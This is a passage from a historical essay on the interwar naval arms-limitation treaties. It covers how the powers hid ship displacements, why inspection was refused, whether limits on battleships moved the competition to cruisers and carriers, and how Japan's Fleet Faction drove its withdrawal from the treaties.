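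Increasing the guns' maximum elevation added little weight but mattered in battle. Without air resistance, a shell's range is proportional to the sine of twice the gun's angle, so raising *Nevada*'s maximum elevation from 15 to 30 degrees would have increased its range by 73 per cent (sin 60° ÷ sin 30° = 1.73). Air resistance made the real gain smaller, but it was still large enough to decide which fleet could open fire first. The treaty measured strength in tons, which could not properly account for the added range.

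Other designers took advantage of the definitions. The treaty left reserve boiler water out of standard displacement, so the British *Nelson* class could carry water in its torpedo protection without counting it. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less fell outside the 1922 definition, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to stay within that limit. The 1930 treaty ended the exemption.

France's case is harder to classify because France acted openly. The two French battleships already under construction in 1935 totaled about 53,000 tons. *Richelieu*, laid down that year, raised the total to 88,000, above the 70,000 that Britain believed France was allowed to build before the end of 1936. France laid down *Jean Bart* less than three weeks before the treaty expired. The French government answered British objections by pointing out that Britain had just set aside the Versailles limits on the German navy without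 consulting France. It also had a textual argument, because the 1922 treaty let France lay down more tonnage in 1931 and the postponement came from the 1930 treaty, which France had not ratified.

### Yamato and the end of the limits

Hoffman shows that the battleship *Yamato* did not violate the treaty, though writers who accuse Japan of cheating often cite the ship. Japan began designing it in 1934, the year Japan gave notice, and laid the keel in 1937, after the treaty had expired. The treaty restricted building and acquiring ships but not designing them.

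Hoffman gives the ship's size as 72,000 tons and calls this twice the old limit, but that figure includes fuel. By the treaty's measure, the ship displaced about 63,000 tons, or 1.8 times the limit. Hoffman also writes that the United States was free to build similar ships by then. This became true only gradually, because the 1936 London treaty held American battleships to 35,000 tons until its members raised the limit in 1938.

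### What other governments knew

Britain had good evidence about *Gorizia* from 1936, and reason to doubt the figures for *Mogami*, because British designers could not see how to fit so many guns and so much speed into 8,500 tons. But British naval intelligence broadly accepted Germany's announced 35,000 tons for *Bismarck* until after the war had begun.

American knowledge of Japan was weaker, and the United States also made the opposite mistake. In the late 1920s and the 1930s, its officers came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate. No foreign naval observers and very few civilians could visit them. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the islands were the only subject on which attachés regularly complained of lacking information, and this lack gradually led American officers who had once scorned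 inspection to want more of it.

The study found nothing in Japanese records to support the suspicion. But the suspicion helped convince Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty, and the study gives it as one reason the United States dropped agreed rules for submarine warfare on the first day of the war. Japan's secrecy about the islands damaged trust even though, on this evidence, Japan was keeping its promise.

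### Why protests were rare

Keith Payne, a former professor of strategic studies, argues in the foreword to Dodge that governments become attached to the process of arms control and avoid calling out violations that might end it. Britain's treatment of Italy fits this description. The Admiralty learned of *Gorizia*'s weight in 1936, but the government kept courting Italy to join the new London treaty, which it did in December 1938. The Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938) reported that Britain had told Italy it did not intend to build battleships above 40,000 tons unless another European country did. *Littorio*, which Italy had announced at 35,000 tons, was already on course to exceed 40,000.

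Britain designed the *King George V* class of battleships to 35,000 tons with 14-inch guns, in line with the 1936 treaty. The Italian ships were more than 5,000 tons heavier and had 15-inch guns. This is the best example in the naval record of a country putting itself at a disadvantage by keeping its word, though the two classes never fought each other.

But there were also practical reasons for silence. By tradition, a country that detected a breach was immediately free of its own obligations, so an accusation raised the question of whether the accuser still considered itself bound. Few people in London wanted to reopen the battleship race over 1,700 tons on a cruiser. An accusation could also reveal how the accuser had found out, a problem political scientists call a disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence may make the next violation harder to detect, or persuade other members that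 complying is foolish.

None of the likely accusers had a perfect record either. The United States had its overweight carriers and gun mountings, and France could answer a British complaint by pointing to Britain's agreement with Germany. The American examples count against Dodge's claim that the United States follows treaties to the letter.

### The trade-off between proof and secrecy

Inspectors could have caught most of the false weights. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments so often refuse inspections. An agreement has to let each side see enough to know that the other is complying, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. When the same inspection would reveal both compliance and militarily useful information, there may be no level of access that satisfies both sides.

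Warships fit this account well. To check a battleship's standard displacement, an inspector would have had to go through it compartment by compartment, subtracting fuel and confirming that all the armour and ammunition were on board. The inspector would also have learned how thick the armour was, where it stopped and how the hull was divided against torpedoes. An enemy could use those facts to choose its shells and firing range. The reports that governments did agree to exchange gave outside dimensions and, later, armament and speed, but omitted the details of protection that would have revealed a ship's weaknesses.

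Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off blocked broader disarmament between the wars. Britain resisted inspection because it feared exposing the weaknesses of its forces, while France wanted inspectors to make sure that Germany remained inferior. They think limits on capital ships succeeded because states could verify them through espionage, without admitting inspectors.

Their model gives a condition for an agreement without inspectors to hold. Suppose that a government tempted to cheat pays *k* to do so in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other side's intelligence detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be what the cheat can lose if the agreement collapses, *G* the value of having the forbidden weapon compared with being caught and punished, and δ the weight of the next period. The agreement can hold if:

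δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the expected penalty and the right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of detection that will do:

τ ≥ [λ(*G* − *S*) − *k*/δ] / [(1 − λ)*S*]

The table uses *S* = 10, λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.9. These numbers are invented, and only the contrast between the rows matters.

| Form of cheating | *G* | *k* | Lowest τ |
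|---|---|---|---|
| A secret battleship | 30 | 1 | 52% |
| An overweight cruiser | 12 | 0.2 | 4% |

A secret battleship would give a country a large advantage, so deterring one requires a good chance that the other signatories would notice it. Naval attachés could provide that chance. An overweight cruiser gives a much smaller advantage, so even poor intelligence should be enough to deter a country from building one.

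Yet several governments built overweight cruisers and nobody built a secret battleship, probably because the penalties differed. The calculation assumes that the victim will abandon the agreement over any breach it detects, and for a cruiser this was not believable. If *S* falls to nearly zero, so does the left side of the condition, and cheating is worthwhile whenever its benefits exceed its drawbacks, however good the other side's spies are. Better inspection would have produced more evidence about *Gorizia*, but Britain already had evidence and did not use it.

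The case also limits Coe and Vaynman's claim about espionage, because espionage could verify the number of capital ships much more reliably than their size. They also assume in their model that intelligence can miss cheating but never reports cheating that isn't there, but American fears about the mandated islands were a false alarm.

The Versailles treaty gave Allied commissions wide powers to inspect German disarmament, yet Germany broke that treaty far more often than the five powers broke the naval treaties, which had no inspection. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study attributes the difference to consent, since the victors imposed Versailles but the naval powers negotiated their own limits. The comparison does not show that inspection is useless, because the Allies sent inspectors to the country they trusted least.

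### Cheating compared with open withdrawal

A generous upper estimate of Japan's gain from false cruiser weights is 48,000 tons. This assumes that the twelve heavy cruisers and four *Mogami*-class cruisers Japan built within the treaty system were each 3,000 tons over their announced weight. The American shortfall against the treaty allowance was eight times as large, about 391,000 tons on the 1938 estimate.

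The extra weight seems to have had little effect in battle. Hoffman attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, and denies that any of these depended on ship size. That goes slightly too far, since a heavier cruiser can carry more weapons, as Hoffman acknowledges elsewhere. But aircraft decided most later engagements, and the United States won almost all the remaining surface battles. Italy gained even less from the extra weight. Three of the four cruisers in *Gorizia*'s class sank on one night in March 1941 off Cape Matapan in Greece, after meeting British battleships whose shells no extra cruiser armour could have stopped.

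Withdrawal had much larger effects than cheating. Japan completed no new battleship while the limits applied to it, but within a year of their expiry it had started building the largest one ever built. Its notice of withdrawal also ended the 1922 treaty for the other four powers, which concealed tonnage had not done. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, traces the breakdown to gaps in the system's coverage of regions and weapon types, an explanation that does not depend on cheating.

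The United States, Britain and France had put up with years of false reports about cruisers, but they would not keep the 35,000-ton limit on battleships once Japan had withdrawn and stopped reporting at all. In February 1938, Japan refused to tell them whether its new battleships would exceed that limit, and its withdrawal entitled it to refuse. By the summer, the three governments had agreed to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons.

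## Whether limits on battleships moved the competition to other ships

The 1922 treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but signatories could legally build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they could afford. Costlow argues that Britain and Japan shifted their building to those ships, so the treaty moved the competition instead of ending it. He quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who concluded that the conference "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. He also quotes Asada, who writes that Japan's navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

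If the competition only moved to other ships, spending on those ships should have risen by about as much as spending on battleships fell, whereas a smaller race should have lowered total spending. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, present-day historians generally agree that the treaties cut defence spending but did not end the rivalry between naval professionals. The figures support this for Japan, but less clearly for Britain.

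### Spending on new ships

Hansard's *New construction British Empire and Japan* gives yearly spending on new warships and their guns. The Japanese figures are sums voted for the financial year that began in the year shown, and the 1930 figures are estimates.

| | Britain (£ million) | Japan (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 5.0 | 273.3 |
| 1922 | 3.7 | 225.3 |
| 1923 | 5.5 | 116.3 |
| 1924 | 7.3 | 88.0 |
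| 1925 | 8.2 | 88.0 |
| 1927 | 11.2 | 90.0 |
| 1929 | 8.3 | 88.0 |
| 1930 | 6.3 | 81.6 |

Japan's spending on new ships fell by 68 per cent in three years and stayed low for the rest of the decade. This limits how much of the battleship money can have moved to other types. Suppose that a share *a* of the 273 million yen in 1921 was already going to other ships, and that by 1924 capital ships received nothing. The fraction of the battleship money that moved is then:

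*D* = (88 − 273*a*) / [273(1 − *a*)]

*D* is 32 per cent if *a* was zero and 15 per cent if *a* was a fifth. If *a* was about a third, no money moved to other ships. At least two-thirds of what Japan had been spending on battleships therefore left naval construction. The treaty was only one cause of this. Katō Tomosaburō had wanted to drop the eight-eight programme before the conference met, and after the earthquake of 1923 the government had to rebuild Tokyo and Yokohama.

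British spending on new ships, by contrast, tripled between 1922 and 1927. Part of the increase paid for *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the two battleships the treaty allowed it to build, and much of the rest went to cruisers. But Britain had almost no battleship spending to shift to other ships in 1921, because it had only been preparing to build. Its four planned capital ships would have cost about £40 million, or £10 million a year if the work had taken four years. Britain's total spending on new ships exceeded £10 million a year only in 1927 and 1928.

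Britain's total naval spending rose from £48.7 million in 1913–14 to £55.7 million in 1924–25, and the estimate for 1929 was £56.9 million, according to Hansard's *Naval expenditure international*. Consumer prices were about three-quarters higher in 1924 than in 1914, so naval spending in 1924–25 was roughly a third lower in real terms than before the war.

### The ships that the powers built

Total tonnage gives a less favourable picture. The table shows figures in thousands of tons from Hansard's *Naval armaments*. The British row includes the Dominions.

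| | August 1914 | November 1918 | January 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,160 | 2,566 | 1,253 |
| United States | 881 | 1,100 | 1,204 |
| Japan | 522 | 661 | 807 |
| France | 746 | 670 | 496 |
| Italy | 354 | 380 | 311 |
| Together | 4,664 | 5,375 | 4,071 |

Together, the five fleets shrank by 24 per cent between the armistice and 1930, but Britain accounted for all of the net reduction. The American fleet grew by about a tenth and the Japanese fleet by more than a fifth, although both countries had scrapped battleships.

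Much of that growth came from ships that predated the treaty. Hansard (1925) gives the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that each power had laid down since the armistice. The last three columns of the next table come from a November 1931 reply, also in Hansard's *Naval armaments*, on ships then under construction. The destroyer figures include the larger ships that led destroyer flotillas.

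| | Cruisers begun, 1918–25 | Destroyers begun, 1918–25 | Submarines begun, 1918–25 | Cruisers building, 1931 | Destroyers building, 1931 | Submarines building, 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| United States | 10 | 94 | 33 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Japan | 19 | 54 | 45 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 24 | 23 | 2 | 14 | 31 |
| Italy | 2 | 21 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 29 |

The ten American cruisers were the *Omaha* class, which Congress had authorised in 1916, and most of the American destroyers were leftover wartime orders. *Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) records that Japan's 1920 programme already included twelve cruisers, 32 destroyers, 28 submarines and two carriers. Japan had planned to build these ships in addition to its new battleships.

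In November 1931 the five powers were building 75 submarines and no capital ships. France and Italy were building 60 of the submarines. The treaty had let both countries lay down new battleships since 1927, but neither had yet done so. France had begun about 61,000 tons of submarines since 1918, twice the British figure, according to Hansard (1930). Since France chose to build submarines when it was also free to build battleships, the limit on battleships cannot be the main reason for its submarine building.

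Statistical work on arms races does not settle whether limits on battleships moved the competition to other ships. Bolks and Stoll (2000), in *The Arms Acquisition Process*, modelled the number of capital ships the major powers held between 1860 and 1986. They treated the powers as a single system in which each state follows simple decision rules and responds to outside threats and domestic conditions. They counted ships because they thought earlier studies relied too much on spending, and they found that their approach had a good deal of validity. But a model that counts only capital ships cannot show whether the money saved on them went into cruisers.

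### How the ceiling became the standard cruiser

Roskill's claim is strongest for cruisers. They scouted for the battle fleet, raided enemy shipping and protected their own side's trade. By the First World War they normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually had 6-inch guns. After 1922 the leading navies built them at or near the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. These ships became known as treaty cruisers.

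The treaty's rules encouraged navies to build larger cruisers. Because total cruiser tonnage was not limited, a navy that built a smaller cruiser saved money but did not gain the right to build more of them. The smaller ship also risked meeting a foreign cruiser with heavier guns.

But large cruisers predated the treaty. During the war Britain had designed the *Hawkins* class, of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns, to hunt German raiders. American officers in London admired the ships, and in 1920 the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body, received a plan for ten 10,000-ton cruisers. In December 1921 Hughes proposed a limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, in line with the board's advice, which allowed the kind of cruiser his navy already wanted. American designers had also sketched a 12,000-ton cruiser, so the limit may have stopped cruisers from growing further while making 10,000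 tons the normal size.

The General Board wanted a ship that could steam 10,000 miles and reach 35 knots, because the United States had few bases in the Pacific. The 7,050-ton *Omaha* class did not have the range. The board also preferred the 8-inch gun to the 6-inch. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell 100, so a 6-inch gun had to fire two and a half times as fast to throw the same weight. The 6-inch gun could fire faster because its crew loaded it by hand, while the larger shell needed machinery, but it was less accurate beyond 8,000 yards.

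It was hard to fit all this into 10,000 tons, so designers saved weight on armour. In 1921 the board asked for a splinter-proof bridge and a belt of armour beside the machinery, and little else. The ceiling led the Royal Navy to build cruisers that its own experts soon thought unbalanced. In February 1926 the Controller of the Navy, who oversaw shipbuilding, judged the new *Kent* and *London* classes overloaded with guns and poorly protected around their magazines. He suggested a smaller gun of 7 or 7.5 inches.

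The admirals' requests followed the usual pattern of an arms race. In 1923 the British naval staff recommended 17 cruisers of 10,000 tons, and the US Navy's General Board responded by asking for 16. Governments then cut the requests. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government reduced a British programme of eight cruisers to five. Congress authorised eight in 1924 but at first funded only two. The Japanese finance minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, cut 50 million yen from the navy's estimates for 1925 but did not reduce the cruiser programme.

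### The failure at Geneva

President Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva in 1927 to extend the Washington ratios to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. Britain, Japan and the United States met from 20 June to 4 August and failed to agree, mainly because the British and Americans wanted different kinds of cruiser.

The Americans proposed limits of 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, and 180,000 for Japan. They wanted to use 250,000 tons of their share for 25 ships of the maximum size, 10,000 tons. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, totaling about 560,000 tons, to protect its trade routes. A 300,000-ton limit would allow 70 cruisers averaging only 4,300 tons each, or 30 of the maximum size. The American proposal would therefore have given the United States the long-range ships it wanted but left Britain with too few cruisers. To match the British fleet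 under a limit high enough for Britain, the United States would have had to build far more than Congress wanted to pay for.

Britain proposed lower limits on the size and guns of new cruisers, which would have let it afford its 70 ships. The Americans refused, because smaller ships could not cross the Pacific and would leave Britain with an advantage from its many bases. According to Fanning, British delegates also conceded equality with the United States at some meetings and denied it at others. The Americans eventually asked the British and Japanese to work out a compromise, then rejected the result.

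Bad diplomacy made the disagreement worse. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American Admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese shortly before the talks with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" unless they accepted a 10:10:6 ratio. Neither Coolidge nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, tried to rescue the conference. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, dismissed the quarrel as being over "silly little cruisers" and thought economic circumstances would restrain navies better than treaties could.

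The failure had the opposite effect in Washington, where it helped produce the bill for 15 heavy cruisers that Congress passed in 1929. This is the clearest case of the 1922 limits creating a new dispute. Britain and the United States had settled their rivalry in battleships, but within five years they were quarrelling over cruisers, which had mattered much less to their relations.

### The London limits and the escalator clause

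The London treaty of 1930 solved the cruiser problem by dividing the type into heavy cruisers, with guns of more than 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, with smaller guns. The United States got more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. The ministerial answer of March 1931 in Hansard's *Naval armaments* gives the tonnage allowed to each power in 1936. The last row shows Hughes's November 1921 proposal for the same types of ship.

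| | Britain (tons) | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 541,700 | 526,200 | 367,050 | 70% |
| Hughes's offer, 1921 | 540,000 | 540,000 | 324,000 | 60% |

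The totals for Britain and the United States were within 3 per cent of what Hughes had asked for nine years earlier, and Japan's was 13 per cent higher. The period of unlimited building in these types therefore ended with totals for the three largest navies close to those the American government had originally wanted.

Japan's share of heavy cruisers was the most difficult point. Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo agreed that the United States would build its last heavy cruisers slowly and finish them only in 1938. Japan would have 72 per cent of the American strength in 1935, and its share would fall only after the next conference was due to meet. The compromise satisfied the delegations but caused a bitter quarrel in Tokyo.

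France and Italy refused to accept the tonnage totals in Part III of the treaty. Britain worried that it could not build enough destroyers to deal with French submarines, so the treaty included an escalator clause, Article 21. If one of the three parties to Part III decided that new construction by an outside power had materially affected its security, it could raise its own tonnage in whatever types it thought necessary. It had to tell the other two how much it was adding and why, but did not need their consent. They could then make proportionate increases in the same types.

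There was a real risk from the start that competition would move to other ships. The March 1931 answer was based on France having 82,000 tons of submarines under an agreement it had just reached with Britain and Italy. The British government called that figure unacceptable in the long run if Britain was to have only 150,000 tons of destroyers.

Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. The U.S. Department of State's *Retention of naval tonnage* contains that year's correspondence with London and Tokyo. Britain's increase was 27 per cent of its 150,000-ton limit, so Japan could claim a proportional increase of about 28,000 tons, even though the European submarines that worried Britain were no threat to Japan. By 1938 the American allowance was above the 1930 figure by about 40,000 tons for destroyers and 15,600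 tons for submarines. The clause kept the treaty in force and preserved the ratio when an outsider built more, but it did so by raising everyone's limits.

The London treaty also left new gaps, and some building shifted into them. It exempted surface warships of less than 600 tons, and in response Japan and Italy built small, heavily armed torpedo boats. One of Japan's, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934 because it was top-heavy. Once a navy had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, the treaty limited the guns on its new cruisers to 6.1 inches, so Japan and the United States designed large light cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns. These gaps were much smaller than the one the 1922 treaty had left.

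### The hulls that became carriers

Aircraft carriers do not fit well with the argument that limits on battleships moved the competition to other ships, because the 1922 treaty limited carriers too. Costlow even lists them among the ships that Britain and Japan turned away from. But the treaty also helped navies build carriers by letting them convert some unfinished capital ships instead of scrapping them.

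The treaty's scrapping table lists six American battlecruisers, including *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, with an age of zero years. The US Navy completed those two as aircraft carriers in 1927. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi* to convert to carriers, but the 1923 earthquake wrecked *Amagi* on its slipway, so the navy converted the battleship *Kaga* instead.

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* were far more capable than the first American carrier, *Langley*, a former coal ship that could make only about 15 knots. They could exceed 33 knots and carry more than 70 aircraft, and they let the US Navy practise with a large, fast carrier force years before it would probably have had one otherwise. In a January 1929 exercise, *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal. *Akagi* and *Kaga* gave Japan similar experience, and both took part in the attack on Pearl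 Harbor.

Article XIX gave the Americans another reason to develop carriers. Without bases in the western Pacific, the fleet had to bring its own aircraft. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the head of the US Navy, recommended more carrier aviation, longer-range submarines and larger cruisers to make up for the missing bases. In a review of the historian John Kuehn's book *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) accepts Kuehn's argument that the treaty left the US Navy stronger by 1941 even though it froze battleship construction.

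The treaty also restricted carrier construction. At their official 33,000 tons each, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* used 66,000 tons of the American allowance of 135,000. The navy divided the remaining 69,000 among four smaller carriers and could not legally build more until the treaty expired.

The treaty's influence is difficult to separate from that of other changes at the time. Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, point out that the British, American and Japanese navies had to absorb new technology while coping with smaller budgets and arms treaties. Britain had built carriers during the First World War, and Japan had ordered its first before the conference. Aircraft then became much faster and able to carry heavier bombs and torpedoes, though no naval treaty had required these improvements.

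The three navies also responded differently to the same limits. The U.S. Naval Institute says that the treaties and tight budgets made American admirals more inventive, but reinforced British admirals' conservatism and encouraged the Japanese navy to concentrate on a decisive battle between battleships. Japan spent heavily on *Yamato* and its sister ship as soon as the limits expired, which suggests that the treaty was not the main cause of the change to carriers. The treaty probably gave the United States and Japan large carriers several years early, but improvements in aircraft made those carriers more important than battleships.

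### The value of a smaller race

Where competition did move to cruisers, the ships were cheaper than capital ships. A British treaty cruiser cost roughly £2 million. The full 15 heavy cruisers that the London Naval Treaty allowed Britain therefore cost about £30 million, less than the £40 million price of the four capital ships it had planned in 1921.

The gap is wider if one measures the reduction in capital ships from what the admirals had wanted. Before the conference, the General Board proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to Kansas State University. The treaty's ceilings were 1,235,000 tons lower in total. The London treaty allowed the three countries 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, about a third of that reduction. Fanning quotes a saying of the time that the race had slowed from "a fast gallop to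 a slow trot".

More usefully, Costlow advises governments to ask who is likely to do better in whatever a treaty leaves unlimited. Japan did better than the United States in cruisers during the 1920s. Asada considered Japan's heavy cruisers faster and more heavily gunned than the American ones. Part of the reason was extra tonnage, which false figures concealed. Japan also built more of its cruisers sooner, but Congress did more than the treaty to delay American construction.

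If the limits had merely moved money from battleships to other ships, relaxing them in the 1930s should have moved it back, with little change in the total. Battleships did return, and as early as August 1934 The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* expected the main naval powers to start competing in them again. But spending on other ships did not fall. For 1936 the British government asked Parliament for $396.5 million (about £80 million) in naval spending, by TIME's count, which was 40 per cent more than in 1929. Between 1928 and 1939 Britain built five battleships totalling 175,000 tons and 47 cruisers totalling 366,000 tons, according to Julian Lewis' *Warship building*.

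The increase in British spending is evidence against the idea that navies have a fixed amount to spend and that a limit on one type of ship only changes what they buy. It does not show how much the limits had been saving, because Germany's rearmament and Japan's conquests would have raised British spending with or without the treaties.

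## Why Japan stopped accepting the lower ratio

In September 1928 a committee of the Japanese navy concluded that the Washington treaty was "on the whole advantageous" to Japan. Its members, under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō, repeated Katō Tomosaburō's 1921 argument that Japan, as the weaker power, gained by holding Britain and the United States to a 10:10:6 ratio. Six years later the Japanese government called the treaty's continuation "inadmissible" and gave notice to terminate it, although the battleship ratio had not changed. Explanations for the reversal stress injured pride, the navy's war plans or the breakdown of the 1922 settlement in China.

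### The Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction

Two bodies ran the Japanese navy. The Navy Ministry handled money and personnel and had a seat in the cabinet, while the Naval General Staff planned for war. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes how opposition to naval limits, which the ministry's leaders supported, grew during the 1920s, especially among General Staff officers. Historians call the supporters of limits the Treaty Faction and their opponents the Fleet Faction.

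Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer shows that the two groups had different careers. Katō Kanji and his ally Suetsugu Nobumasa had served mainly in the fleet and the General Staff. Yamanashi Katsunoshin and Hori Teikichi, who defended the limits in 1930, had risen through the ministry and had held no important posts at sea.

Katō Kanji and Katō Tomosaburō drew opposite conclusions from Japan's poverty. Katō Kanji argued that the United States needed few warships in peacetime because it could turn its industry to building them once a war began, while Japan could not and therefore needed a large fleet from the start. He also held that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, which made even 70 per cent a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, an onlooker saw him in tears, shouting that war with America had begun.

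Katō Tomosaburō expected trouble from such officers. He considered letting civilians serve as navy minister and placing the General Staff firmly under the ministry, but he died in August 1923 before he could do either. By then Katō Kanji had already become the General Staff's vice-chief. The treaty also harmed the careers of younger men. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before.

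As commander of the Combined Fleet from December 1926, Katō Kanji tried to make up for missing ships with relentless training. On a moonless night in August 1927, four cruisers collided during an exercise, with 120 casualties. Katō told his commanders that the navy needed even more of the kind of drill it had devoted itself to since accepting the 10:10:6 ratio.

At Geneva that summer, the Japanese delegate, Admiral Saitō Makoto, had provisionally backed a formula of 65 per cent for cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. His advisers calculated that this would give Japan 68.7 per cent overall. Ōsumi Mineo, the vice-minister of the navy and an ally of Katō Kanji, made them withdraw the formula because it fell short of 70 per cent.

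Even the Treaty Faction had little room to compromise. Nomura's committee approved of the battleship ratio but called 70 per cent in auxiliary ships "absolutely necessary" for Japan's existence. The factions agreed almost entirely on that figure, but disagreed about whether Japan should risk a break with the United States to get it.

### The quarrel over the right of supreme command

According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the cabinet set three demands for the London conference of 1930: 70 per cent of American tonnage in auxiliary ships as a whole, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines. The compromise Reed and Matsudaira worked out met the first demand almost exactly. It gave Japan 60 per cent in heavy cruisers on paper, though more until 1936. It allowed 52,700 tons of submarines, about a third less than Japan wanted.

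Wakatsuki Reijirō, the former prime minister who led the delegation, thought Japan had won most of what it asked for. Katō Kanji, by now chief of the General Staff, compared the terms to a pie crust without the filling. The war plan relied on submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, so an overall ratio of 70 per cent could not make up for limits on those ships.

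The delegation could not agree on what to tell Tokyo. Navy Minister Takarabe Takeshi signed a joint telegram on 14 March asking the government to accept. On 26 March a second telegram from him arrived, urging the government to hold out even if the conference failed. The next day Emperor Hirohito told Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who was running the Navy Ministry in Takarabe's absence, to conclude the treaty quickly in the interest of world peace. The cabinet then sent instructions to accept.

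The constitution of 1889 left room to attack this decision as illegal. Under Article 11 the emperor commanded the army and navy, and by custom the chiefs of staff advised him on command without going through the cabinet. Article 12 let him set their peacetime size but did not specify whose advice he should take. Hori argued that the government should decide the size of the fleet because it required money and was therefore a political question. The General Staff, the opposition Seiyūkai party and right-wing groups replied that the cabinet had usurped the right of supreme command by overriding the chief of staff. Katō Kanji tried to appeal to the emperor to stop the treaty, although the National Diet Library notes that he had at one point seemed to accept the compromise.

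The government won, with help from public opinion and from Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. But Hamaguchi's cabinet had promised to make up for the missing ships as far as the budget allowed. The navy asked for 500 million yen and refused to settle for less than 378 million. In July, before ratification, the Supreme Military Council, the emperor's senior military advisers, had already told the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the London limits after 1936.

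### Assassinations and the purge

In November 1930 a right-wing gunman shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of the wound the following August. On 15 May 1932 young naval officers killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in his official residence. Three of the plotters came from the academy classes affected by the 1922 cuts. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* lists Inukai, as leader of the Seiyūkai, among the treaty's opponents in 1930, so the killers were attacking party government as a whole.

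Ōsumi became navy minister in 1933 and retired Yamanashi, Hori and other senior supporters of the treaties. This "Ōsumi purge" removed the admirals with the most professional authority to tell a cabinet that a lower ratio could serve Japan. Saitō Makoto, by then prime minister, traced the turmoil to Katō Kanji's hostility to Katō Tomosaburō's policy at Washington.

Katō Tomosaburō's death does not fully explain the moderates' defeat in 1934. Asada gives great weight to his personal authority, which no successor could match, but the moderates got the London treaty ratified seven years after he died, without anyone of his standing.

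### The steps out of the treaty system

Japan's army began seizing Manchuria in September 1931. In March 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations, whose members had condemned the conquest. The next naval conference was due in 1935, and Britain, the United States and Japan held preparatory talks in London from October to December 1934.

Japan proposed a common upper limit for all the main navies, below which each could build what it needed. It also wanted to abolish or severely restrict the ships it called aggressive. Papers Past's *Naval Talks in London* carries a report that the American delegate, Norman Davis, refused to accept Japan's claim to equality.

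The Japanese tried to avoid acting alone. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister’s Office* (1934), Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo asked Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, whether Japan really had to denounce the treaty "single-handed". Simon refused to join in. Matsudaira also sounded out the French, who reacted unfavourably. On 29 December Ambassador Saitō Hiroshi delivered the notice in Washington. He explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan sought the "discontinuance of the ratio system".

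Two days earlier, the American ambassador in Tokyo had predicted in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1934) that Japan would compromise before the treaty expired, because he thought it could not afford a naval race. The army and navy would take about 47 per cent of the next budget, and Grew expected the national debt to reach 9.9 billion yen in 1936, against a national income of 10.6 billion in 1930. These figures were at least as discouraging as those that had persuaded Katō Tomosaburō in 1921. Financial weakness had helped bring Japan into the treaty, but it could not keep Japan there because the officials who worried about it no longer controlled the navy.

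The formal conference opened in December 1935. Japan again asked for a common upper limit, the others again refused, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. According to an American statement on ibiblio, every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to continue the ratios.

The Second London treaty of March 1936 therefore set no totals or ratio. It limited the size of individual ships, cut the largest battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, and required members to exchange building plans in advance. Its escalator clauses were far looser than the 1930 clause, which had preserved the ratio. The gun limit would return to 16 inches unless both Japan and Italy accepted 14 by April 1937, and neither did. Members could also abandon the limits on ship size if a country outside the treaty exceeded them, as they did for battleships in 1938.

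Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old limits expired. The table shows how many battleships the five Washington powers began.

| | Laid down, 1923–36 | Laid down, 1937–38 |
|---|---|---|
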